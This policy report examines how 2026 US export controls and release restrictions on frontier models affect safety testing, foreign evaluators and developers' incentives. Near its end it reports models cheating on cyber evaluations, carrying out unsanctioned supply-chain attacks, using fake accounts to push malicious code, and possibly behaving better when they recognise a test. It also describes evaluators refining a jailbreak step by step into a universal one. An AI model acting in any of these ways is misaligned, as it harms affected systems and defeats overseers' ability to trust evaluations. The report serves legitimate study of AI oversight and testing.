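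Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had gone further in May, when he said officials were considering a process that would release models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). What followed was unlike Food and Drug Administration approval, which drug companies cannot opt out of. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* points out that the draft order let developers stay out, and that President Trump cancelled even this version an hour before signing because it might slow innovation. The order he signed in June was also voluntary, so any compulsion comes from the tools that Kessler mentioned.

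Those tools reward testing only if officials act on the results and can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Otherwise, a developer does best to run the easiest test that wins approval. Bans and approvals that don't follow the results would therefore be strong evidence against this position, and the June order is a mixed example. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. If CAISI did assess the models before the letter went out, the order fits this position reasonably well.

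Other evidence fits this view badly. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak had been public for three days without prompting an order. An unnamed official also told Axios, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own national security apparatus was "hardened". No developer can meet that condition by testing its model better. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a controlled item reaching people who should not have it, and the word "now" suggests that Anthropic's new safeguards played some part in the decision.

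Scholars who favour approval regulation ask for more than a power to block releases. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) asks governments to consider approval regulation seriously, but makes seven recommendations for groundwork before they apply it to frontier models. Three of these are urgent, because approval cannot be effective without significant work on them first. The United States acquired a working power to block releases in June 2026, before it had finished the framework for its voluntary review, so the June order is a poor test of what these scholars propose.

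### The case that restrictions weaken testing

Two days after the order, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Commerce to lift it. When SC Media reported on the letter in *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, it had 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code, so officials should not treat that ability as offensive.

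Stamos thought that officials had misread Amazon's findings. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that they were apparently alarmed by Fable's ability to write a "proof of concept", which is code that demonstrates a vulnerability. Attackers can build on such code, but defenders also use it to learn how to protect a system. According to Stamos, only the restricted Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. The signatories wrote that such research is meant to improve products, and a security team would have used Amazon's report that way, but the government used it as grounds for taking the product away.

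This affects anyone who finds a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) described the dispute as becoming one over whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Anthropic had brought in an outside researcher, who had helped set up the Pentagon's bug bounty programme, to assess Amazon's concerns. The administration responded by portraying the researcher as a "radical Democrat". Independent experts who expect similar treatment have a reason to decline such requests, though the insult alone doesn't show that any have.

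The letter provides less evidence about safety evaluation than this argument needs. Its signatories mainly complained about losing a tool for testing other software, not about losing the chance to test Fable. The two activities do draw on the same people. Someone who uses a model every day to look for bugs is well placed to notice when its safeguards fail and to judge whether the failure matters. But a ban could badly slow software repair while a smaller group of specialists kept testing the model as before.

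Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said the letter contradicts itself, SC Media reported. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are not uniquely good at finding flaws, but also objected that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Both statements can be true if the models are somewhat better than their rivals, but then the harm to defenders is only moderate.

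Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder Katie Moussouris, makes the more technical argument that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. If she is right, a developer can't remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris had read Amazon's report. She also helped to create bug-reporting programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon, sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and spent years renegotiating an international export-control agreement whose wording had accidentally covered the reporting of vulnerabilities.

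When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter classifier, Moussouris took this as confirmation of her prediction. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* argues that every American developer is now under pressure to block too much so that the government does not single it out. Anthropic has acknowledged blocking more harmless requests, but Moussouris offers no measurements for the rest of the industry. OpenAI's strict safeguards on GPT-5.6 fit her account, but OpenAI gave its own reasons for them.

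Blocking too much affects testing as well as customers. A developer can respond to a report of worrying behaviour by finding out how dangerous the behaviour is, or by blocking everything that resembles it. Blocking is quicker and visible to officials, but outsiders who work with the public version then learn more about the filter and less about the model behind it.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) raise a related worry about rules that apply to a model because of the computing power used to train it, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations in the Biden administration's 2023 order. They argue that officials chose computing power because they could count it, and then began to treat it as the danger itself. Once a measure becomes a target, companies find ways to meet it that weaken its connection with the harm it stood for. Small specialised systems far below the threshold can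 be useful as weapons, and a large model above it may pose little risk. Compliance also costs small laboratories proportionately more, since large firms can more easily afford secure facilities and staff to deal with evaluators.

If release depended on safety tests, developers could likewise concentrate on the official benchmark and neglect dangers it leaves out. This extends Gupta and Reddie's argument beyond their evidence. They do not reject thresholds, but want governments to base them on live, adversarial tests of what a system can do instead of on computing power, and to use the results to update export controls. Executive Order 14409 partly follows that advice, because its threshold depends on measured cyber capability. Keeping its benchmark secret makes it harder to train a model to pass, but does not address dangers outside cybersecurity.

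A rule against publishing model weights would also remove a kind of outside scrutiny that voluntary agreements don't replace. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. A researcher who has the weights can test without asking permission, remove the safeguards to see what the model can do, repeat an experiment on an unchanged copy and publish any result. A researcher who uses a hosted model can do little of this without the company's agreement, and the company can change the model or close the account at any time.

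In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that such a rule would also push people towards models that nobody monitors. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and only 30 host public cloud centres with the necessary chips. Downloadable models are one of the few ways the rest can have advanced AI of their own. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Auditors, who could previously see some of what users did, would then see much less.

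Gomes supports this with several facts about evasion. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. These facts show that people get round restrictions on chips and workplace AI tools, but not that models received less testing as a result. When Commerce withdrew Fable, many users probably moved to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which had already been through plenty of testing.

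Gomes acknowledges that open weights also make tests less informative in one respect. In 2024, Qi and colleagues broke a model's safety training by training it further on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A pre-release test therefore covers the version the developer published, while people may be running an altered one. Keeping the weights private doesn't solve the problem, because the attack also worked on a closed model whose owner let customers adapt it. Gomes wants governments to put safeguards into the chips instead, and accepts that restrictions do less harm when people have a monitored alternative.

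If controls fail to keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, any loss of testing brings no benefit in return. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials track controlled goods by methods such as serial numbers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is less dismissive and thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

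All these arguments assume that nobody adequately replaces the testers that restrictions exclude or discourage. They would look much weaker if outsiders kept reporting as many serious flaws after a restriction as before. Anthropic's new reporting programme and CAISI's extra tests of GPT-5.6 suggest this could happen. But the programme was only an announcement, and CAISI's staff cannot fully replace independent researchers, who can publish without a government's consent. A fair count would have to record who found each flaw, to show whether foreign and unaffiliated testers were still finding them.

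### The case that the form of the rule decides

Some of the sharpest critics of the June order want the government to have the power it used. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted such a power, provided that a statute governed it. Anthropic had just lost its main product and had reason to prefer a process it could contest, but the law it was accepting could also be used against it again. Transformer thought a licensing regime might be necessary but called the June version the worst kind, partly because the government acted only after release.

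The Center for American Progress concedes even more, allowing that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects that one president can now decide in secret which models the public gets. Officials could let a favoured company release a model while holding back its competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. It therefore wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models and to require disclosure and court review of its use.

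These arguments are about abuse of power, but they also have consequences for testing. A developer that knows the criteria can run the relevant tests early, while it still has time to retrain the model. If the rule applies to everyone, a competitor gains nothing by skipping the tests. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, whose signatories did not all favour regulation, asked that any rules include time to fix a problem before penalties follow. That would make it less risky for a company to report a flaw.

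Under a discretionary system, good relations with officials may help a developer more than good testing. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that developers can take their case directly to President Trump, and that some have made sizable donations to him or to related projects. This gives a developer with a limited budget and an uncertain launch date something other than testing to spend money on, though it doesn't establish that a donation has ever sped up a release.

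Discretion also seems to have made companies reluctant to ask questions. In late June, industry representatives told Politico that they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). One unnamed adviser said it felt like "walking on eggshells". Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association said there was a "real need for a formal process". If companies are afraid to ask what the policy is, they probably also hesitate to volunteer ambiguous test results.

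Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work" and had not hired the experts they needed. He called the result an "almost vibes-based system". Khan also said the policy had produced an almost complete moratorium on new releases, but that soon went out of date, since the public could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within two weeks. His complaint about staffing has better support. The Brennan Center reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the bodies in charge of the new tests, has lost a third of its staff. It is also unclear who has the final say if officials and a developer disagree about a result, or if the 30 days run out before the government has finished.

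Kessler's testimony shows how an order can bypass expertise the government already has. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler confirmed that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval and that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on model releases.

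Several organisations want Congress to write those rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* warns that without a statute the government will keep stretching export controls and similar powers. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that legislation is better because it would also bind the next administration. Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, also wants lawmakers to decide when officials may shut down a model.

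A statute creates its own problems for testing. Mark and Scher think approval regulation is sound policy and needs an act of Congress, but they warn that the procedures agencies must follow may be too slow for AI. A regulator could end up requiring outdated tests for new models. Published criteria are also easier to game, as Gupta and Reddie's argument implies. Officials could publish the procedure and keep the test questions secret, but outsiders would then have to trust that the questions are good.

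A general rule can also expand beyond its original limits. Loesel describes how China began in 2022 with a register of algorithms, which its designers meant to be a light requirement. In 2023 the government added security assessments for public AI services, and regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. Developers in such a system have to work to prove that their models are politically reliable. Critics of discretionary orders could fairly answer that Chinese regulators always had too much discretion, but if every failure of a formal system is blamed on leftover discretion, no evidence could refute their theory.

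The theory becomes testable once its holders say in advance what a good process includes. It depends on developers responding to how predictable a rule is, not only to how severe it is. If they tested as widely and reported as openly under improvised orders as under published ones, the form would matter for fairness but not for safety evaluation. In the months after June, Anthropic promised government testers more access and computing power, following the kind of order that a simple version of the theory predicts would damage cooperation. This is some evidence against that version, though the promises may have come from fear and may not last, and Anthropic had been working with officials before the order.

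### Three questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement is about who may test. Supporters of approval expect a regulator to bring in people with security clearances and a legal right to examine the weights. Security researchers expect restrictions to exclude foreigners, independent experts and others whom officials distrust. Both can happen at once, so judging the effect on testing requires knowing what each group can find, as well as how many testers there are. Critics of discretionary orders think a well-written rule could add official testers without excluding the others.

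Another question is whether developers and researchers suffer for what they find. Nobody in the debate defends punishing an honest discovery. The official who spoke to Fox Business blamed Anthropic's response to the flaw rather than the flaw itself. But developers will act on what they believe the government punished. Anthropic has said publicly that one narrow jailbreak was enough to get a model withdrawn, and a company that believes this has less reason to look for others.

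It is unclear how waiting periods and official criteria affect the range of dangers that testers examine. Extra weeks before release help only if someone uses them to test, and a government with too few specialists may not. Official criteria could lead developers that now test little to test more, but developers that already test widely, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, might use the criteria as a reason to test only what is required.

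## Who is allowed to test a restricted model

Limits on who may use a model also limit who may test it. They can exclude a developer's own foreign evaluators, outside firms that employ foreigners, and foreign government institutes. In the clearest case from 2026, UK AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before the model's release on 1 September. There is much less evidence about developers' own evaluators, and most of it is legal analysis of what could happen to them.

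### Foreign staff and contractors

The June order barred foreigners from two named models, so Anthropic's foreign testers could not work on either. Deemed-export rules could also affect evaluators without such an order, because a model's answers may contain controlled technology even when the model itself is not export-controlled. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* gives the example of a pre-release test of weapons-related or cyber capabilities, which could release controlled information to whoever runs it. Unlike most employees, evaluators routinely ask models for such information, often using versions with the safeguards removed.

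This theory fitted the June letter badly but applies much better to a weapons evaluation. Testers choose questions because the answers would be dangerous, and the rules may well cover the information in a correct answer.

A developer can apply for a licence, but each application covers only one foreign employee, and officials assess that person's résumé for the risk of diversion. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the decision. Existing exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern military items, are stricter, with a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security expects companies to keep some employees out of certain weapons evaluations altogether, because developers can't always predict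 which rules a model's answer will fall under. Those employees could still use the model for other work.

Contractors have a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned companies after the June order that a deemed export can occur when foreign employees, contractors or affiliates use a controlled model "directly or indirectly", or when company systems send it requests automatically. The firm was writing for business customers, but its description closely fits an evaluation company, whose software runs a test many times without supervision and whose staff then read the transcripts. To comply, the company would have to find out which of its people can reach the model or its answers, and through which tools. A small firm with a few foreign engineers might decide that the contract is not worth the trouble.

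Nobody has published the number of evaluators such a rule would affect, and Just Security notes that company-level numbers are not public. It cites two broader figures. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This overstates the reach of a deemed-export rule, because it includes naturalised citizens, permanent residents and Americans who studied abroad. The make-up of evaluation teams may also differ from that of researchers in general. The other figure, from MacroPolo's talent tracker, is relevant to the strictest rules. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences including NeurIPS 2024, 38% earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Some of them work outside the United States, and some are no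 longer Chinese citizens.

The wording of the June order leaves some doubt about who was covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the order as applying to "any foreign national", including Anthropic's employees, and Fortune (2026) described those employees as non-citizens. Read literally, both terms include permanent residents. Just Security uses the regulations' term, "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents. A company that has to comply the same evening will probably choose the wider reading and sort out the difference later.

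According to Just Security, Anthropic's suspension extended to its foreign employees. But there is no public account of any internal evaluation that stopped, slowed or moved to other testers between 12 and 30 June, so any loss of internal testing can only be inferred from the terms of the order. Some safety work continued, since Anthropic built and tested its new classifier in those weeks, presumably with staff who still had access. There is direct evidence that some testing outside the company was lost. 0DIN, which collects jailbreaks from a community of researchers, says its testing of Fable 5 ended when Anthropic suspended access. Its researchers were excluded regardless of nationality, because Anthropic had shut the model off for everyone.

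According to a report by The Information, cited by Just Security, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

### UK AISI and Mythos 5.1

UK AISI has no legal right to test an American model. It depends on developers' consent, which it has usually received. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026, the institute published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

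Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, and announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI the model before launch, although it had given comparable American organisations access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's finding that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access.

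Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reports that the company did not link the decision to the institute's critical findings about Mythos 5 in July. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American developers. The British government was more careful in public, where a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

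On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to either outlet. However, a senior administration official defended the request to Politico, saying that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

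It is less clear which models the request affected. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. All three models launched on 22 September, two days before the request became public. If officials made the request before the launch, UK AISI lost the chance to test these models while the developers could still easily change them. If they made it afterwards, it mattered mostly for later models and for versions with reduced safeguards, since the institute could use the public versions like any customer.

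On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the government. Reuters, whose story ran in the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), got no immediate comment from the president's representatives or either company. If the Telegraph was right, the reversal removed an obstacle to early access, but neither developer had to share anything.

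The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in the second week of September, three months after the model's launch and after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released the successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access, according to Bloomberg. The EU AI Act gives stronger rights to the European Commission's AI Office, which may request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI notes that laboratories are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. ENISA's delay shows how slow it can be to negotiate access, but not how well the AI Office's legal powers work.

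### Whether the government caused the exclusion

Several facts point to US government involvement in choosing who gets access. The September request came from a named office, and a British official confirmed it. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more "domestic and international partners", which suggests that officials had a say in who would get access next. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* had already cited a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that the partner lists for restricted Anthropic and OpenAI models now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary. The index of withheld framework records is consistent with CNBC's account, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 while officials were clearing partners by name.

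None of this establishes that officials told Anthropic to exclude UK AISI from the tests before the 1 September launch. The press reported the request more than three weeks after the launch, and the official who called it a standing policy did not say when it began. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to GPT-6 Astra before release at almost the same time, which seems to conflict with such a policy. The two cases are compatible if American agencies had already finished testing Astra, because the policy was about who tested first. They are also compatible if officials were stricter with Anthropic, which they had already punished once, or if Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI.

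Mythos 5 also went only to vetted organisations, yet UK AISI tested it with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, so a restricted customer list doesn't explain the exclusion either.

The main rival explanation for why American bodies got Mythos 5.1 and UK AISI did not is that Anthropic had paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models. It did so after models reached real systems during tests that summer, including one at UK AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this testing had resumed under new conditions by 31 August, so the pause alone does not explain the difference, although a disagreement over the conditions might.

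Government pressure probably contributed. It explains the difference between American and British testers better than the pause does, and the administration later defended such a policy. But Anthropic has not confirmed it, and the timing is also consistent with the company having decided on its own, perhaps because it expected officials to object. The result for UK AISI was the same either way, but the distinction matters to anyone writing rules, because withdrawing a request does not stop a company from fearing another.

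Commentators also disagreed about whether the exclusion was a single decision or the start of a trend. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come". On this reading, the US government regards its lead in AI as a security asset and sees a British-led network of testers as a possible attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The reported reversal in October counts against the strongest form of this prediction, but only a series of later launches could show whether it is right. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded instead that an institute with no power to demand models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. British law could require tests before a model goes on sale in Britain, but such a law would be hard to apply to a model that only American organisations may use.

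### What an excluded tester contributes

The partial jailbreak of Fable 5 by UK AISI gives some idea of what is lost when UK AISI is excluded from testing. A few days of work in "a brief initial testing window" revealed more about the weak points of Fable's safeguards than any other outside test that Anthropic described. Anthropic's launch post credited no other outside tester with progress towards a universal jailbreak.

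The explanation is partly skill and partly access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 2025 Anthropic gave government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations it never released, and internal security information. With that access, researchers from UK AISI and CAISI built automated systems that improved an attack step by step. According to Anthropic, the researchers turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one, which the company then used to strengthen its defences. A customer who finds a weakness after release sees only refusals and answers, so can't tell which layer of the safeguards failed.

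UK AISI also looks for behaviour that a cyber threshold doesn't cover. On 28 September, it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI had also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which matters to anyone who accepts benchmark scores without further checks.

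An independent institute that tests a model can also dispute the developer's interpretation of the results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised more often that they were in a test, in which case their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they act in use.

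CAISI could fill some of the gap, but Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that UK AISI has more overall capacity. In July 2026, a month after the first export restrictions, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two institutes were still cooperating, so a rule that put American agencies first could have let them divide the work.

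Nobody knows what the institute would have found in Mythos 5.1. It may have found very little, since the model was an update to one that UK AISI had already studied. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model, so outside testers could learn something about Mythos 5.1 by testing Fable. But Fable's safeguards hide the capabilities that testers most want to measure, and any flaw they find is in a product that customers already have.

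### The security case for limits

The administration said it wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared new models with partners. This is a reasonable concern for a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. People who maintain important software need time to fix it, and each new organisation with early access is another place from which the model could be stolen. The danger is greatest for versions without safeguards.

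Hurel and colleagues set out the risks of outside testing in more detail. Their report for RUSI, which Google supported financially, draws on three workshops in late 2025 and on contributions from 39 experts. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model itself
- reconstruction of its capabilities from its answers
- tampering with the model
- jailbreaks, including ones that testers discover
- accidental exposure of confidential material
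- stolen passwords or keys
- access that stays open after the work has finished.

Any of these could lead to weaponisation. The list covers private evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators, so it applies to UK AISI only by analogy. But the same things could go wrong at a government institute, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to target one.

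These risks are a better reason to limit access than to limit it by nationality. An American contractor with weak passwords is a greater danger than a British official working on a sealed network. The strongest argument for considering nationality is that a foreign state can pressure its citizens or the relatives they left behind. This argument applies to some countries far more than others, and it is a poor reason to treat a Canadian engineer like a colleague with close ties to a hostile government.

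Better security at UK AISI would not satisfy an official who simply wants American agencies to see the model first, but a fixed head start would. If American agencies had a week or two alone with a model and UK AISI then tested it before launch, both governments could get most of what they want, provided the developer scheduled enough time for both. If UK AISI is instead asked to wait until the Americans have finished, it has no assurance of testing the model before launch, particularly when CAISI has so few staff and developers are in a hurry.

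### Vetting staff by risk

For decades, defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used technology control plans to employ foreigners around controlled technology. These written procedures state who may see what and under which conditions. BIS looks for plans that include management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI developers adopt such plans and also log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. An ordinary company records who opened which file, but a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file.

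Just Security proposes roughly three levels of screening, based on the harm that a person's access could cause. Most employees would be checked only for immigration status and against government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would have their foreign contacts reviewed more closely. The few who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face the most rigorous scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks, under criteria adapted from government security clearances.

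The arms regulations, though strict, offer a precedent. One section permits certain transfers if the recipient company screens employees for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents, or business ties. Nationality alone does not bar someone from access under that section. An evaluator who left a country 15 years ago and has no remaining links to it could pass the screening, though undisclosed business there might disqualify a colleague.

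Evaluators would bear more of this burden than most of their colleagues. Nearly all of them would fall into the middle level, and anyone who prepares a model without safeguards for a capability test could easily belong in the highest. Recruitment would probably slow, and some specialists would rather work elsewhere than answer questions about their families. These losses would still be much smaller than those from a blanket ban. The checks would be harder for an independent evaluator than for a large developer, because the evaluator might have to run them with a fraction of the staff.

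Employment law complicates vetting the people who test restricted models. California, where most of the developers are based, requires an employer that commissions certain background reports to disclose the inquiry in writing, get permission and let the employee request a copy. But Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, testified to the Senate that a company should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. The federal government could help by keeping the sensitive material and sending the company only a recommendation. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June order already allows agencies to help AI companies with "personnel vetting". Officials would then influence who works on a private company's safety tests, so employees would need a way to challenge a bad recommendation.

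Vetting doesn't solve the hardest cases. Chinese nationals would still need licences for some work and could not get them for other work. A developer also has no authority to vet a foreign institute's employees. The British government already vets its own staff, and the United States could accept those checks, for instance through a licence exception for evaluators.

### Secure access for outside testers

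Developers can also reduce the risk by controlling how testers access the model. Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels, from sending prompts to inspecting the weights. The last column of this table adds an inference about how American export rules would treat each level if a licence requirement applied to the model.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it is good for | Likely export position |
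|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers, with basic documentation | Basic outside checks and finding vulnerabilities | Contested, as with any hosted model |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, fuller documentation, the ability to train the model further | Drawing out capabilities that ordinary prompts miss | Unclear, and dependent on what the documents and data reveal |
| White-box | Weights, architecture, training data and the developer's own findings | The most accurate assessment of risk | Probably a release of technology |

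Each step down the table makes the evaluation more rigorous, a leak more harmful, and a foreign tester's legal position weaker. A developer worried about export law would therefore tend to offer foreign testers black-box access, even where deeper access would produce a better test. Hurel and colleagues note that testers with black-box access alone can try only a limited number of inputs and may misidentify the cause of the behaviour they observe.

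To make deeper access safer, Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar security principles. Testers should get only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if an attacker will eventually get in. The report sorts its measures into technical, procedural and contractual, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. Assigning them is useful because only the developer can fix faults in its own systems, but it can't see whether someone in the tester's office has shared a password.

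Anthropic has applied a version of this since August 2026, asking every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests run in an isolated environment with no internet access, which the tester checks beforehand. The instructions define what the model may do, and a monitor ends any run that goes beyond them. Some realistic tests need a live connection, and a small evaluator may struggle to meet all the conditions. But the conditions depend on how a tester works rather than on its nationality, so a careful foreign institute can meet them even if a careless American firm can't.

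There is no agreement on how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models commits its signatories to give independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to versions without safeguards where appropriate, but does not define the phrase. RUSI argues that the real problem with tiers is accountability, meaning who sets them, on what published criteria, and how an excluded tester can appeal. It contrasts the AI Office's powers, which are set out in a public statute, with the classified threshold in the American executive order. In September 2026, UK AISI had no published criteria to meet and nowhere to appeal. Officials could have published criteria and set up an appeals process without giving up their claim to test first.

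### China's Announcement No. 48

China also issued restrictions on the export of model weights, in Announcement No. 48 of October 2026. Their effect on foreign evaluators would depend on the kind of test. Someone in London who sends prompts to a model hosted in China receives only its answers, so a control confined to weights would not obviously apply. A tester who needs to run the model on a British government network or inspect its internals would need the weights, so the control could apply. This could affect work such as the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. If foreign institutes had to rely on a Chinese developer's own servers, the developer could watch their tests, change the model between tests or cut off access.

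## Whether developers search less for flaws that could block a release

A developer that finds a serious flaw in its own model may have to delay or withdraw the model. If nobody else would have found the flaw, the developer could have avoided this by not searching. Critics of release restrictions conclude that developers will search less. Whether they do should depend mostly on how likely outsiders are to find the flaw anyway and how likely officials are to restrict a model when its developer reports a flaw.

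### When another round of testing pays

A small model makes the incentive clearer. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any company. A developer is considering one more round of tests before a launch. The round costs c and finds a flaw with probability p. If the developer skips it, outsiders find that flaw after launch with probability q, and the developer then suffers harm H (lost customers, lawsuits, repairs) plus a restriction that costs it L. If the developer finds the flaw first, it fixes and reports it and so avoids H, but officials impose the restriction anyway with probability s. The test pays when

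p[q(H + L) − sL] > c

Suppose c = 1, p = 0.5, H = 40 and L = 18. If q = 0.3 and s = 1, the left side is 0.5 × (0.3 × 58 − 18), or −0.3, so the developer does not test. The table compares this with two other cases, and with what the test would be worth if officials had no power to restrict models.

| Outsiders find the flaw (q) | Reporting brings a restriction (s) | Left side | Left side with no restrictions (L = 0) | Does the developer test? |
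|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | 6 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1 | 8.4 | 12 | Yes |

The left side equals p[qH + (q − s)L], so the threat of a restriction encourages testing when q is larger than s and discourages it when s is larger. When q = 0.6 and s = 1, the threat still discourages testing, but outsiders are now so likely to find the flaw that the harm alone justifies the test.

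With these numbers, the critics' case is sensitive to small changes in q and s. When q is 0.3, the developer tests if s is below about 0.85, and when s is 1, it tests if q is above about 0.35. The case is much less sensitive if most of the harm falls on other people, as it would in a cyberattack. If the developer bears a harm of only 10 and is sure it will face a restriction, testing is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.71.

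The model leaves out conscience, reputation, legal duties and concealment. Some staff would test because they don't want to help attackers, and a law or contract may require a test that the company would not otherwise find worthwhile. A company can advertise thorough testing to improve its reputation, but may be embarrassed by what it finds. Concealment affects the result most. A developer that fixes a flaw and tells nobody avoids the restriction that reporting it would bring, so with q = 0.3 the left side rises to 8.7. A company confident of keeping the secret would therefore still test, but the restriction would lead it not to report the flaw to officials.

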